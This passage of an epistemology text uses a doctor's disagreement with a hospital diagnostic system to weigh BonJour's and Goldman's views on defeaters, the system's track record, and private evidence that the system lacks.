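If Leila knows these figures and nothing else sets this patient apart, she isn't justified in keeping her diagnosis. The system's answer is a defeater even if she happens to be right. BonJour and Goldman can agree here, but they may disagree if the hospital installed the system this morning and she has heard nothing about its record. On Goldman's condition about available processes, her belief loses its justification if she could have believed the system and would then have changed her mind. BonJour would say that she has no reason yet to prefer its answer to her own. BonJour's verdict seems better, because a doctor who deferred to every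 new machine on the ward would sometimes defer to a bad one.

If Leila does know the figures, she is still better off dividing her confidence among the three possibilities and ordering a test to tell them apart than simply adopting the system's diagnosis. A probability of 68% is weak support for an outright belief, and there is a one in six chance that both she and the system are wrong. If one of the diseases is deadly and its treatment harmless, she may also have good reason to start that treatment before she believes the diagnosis.

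She may also have evidence that the averages leave out. Perhaps the patient has just told her, in confidence, that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago, and this isn't in his record. The system's 80% is a poor guide to this case because it comes from cases in which the system could get the information it needed. With the patient's permission, she can enter the fact and run the system again. If its answer still differs from hers, the missed tablets no longer give her a reason to set aside its track record.
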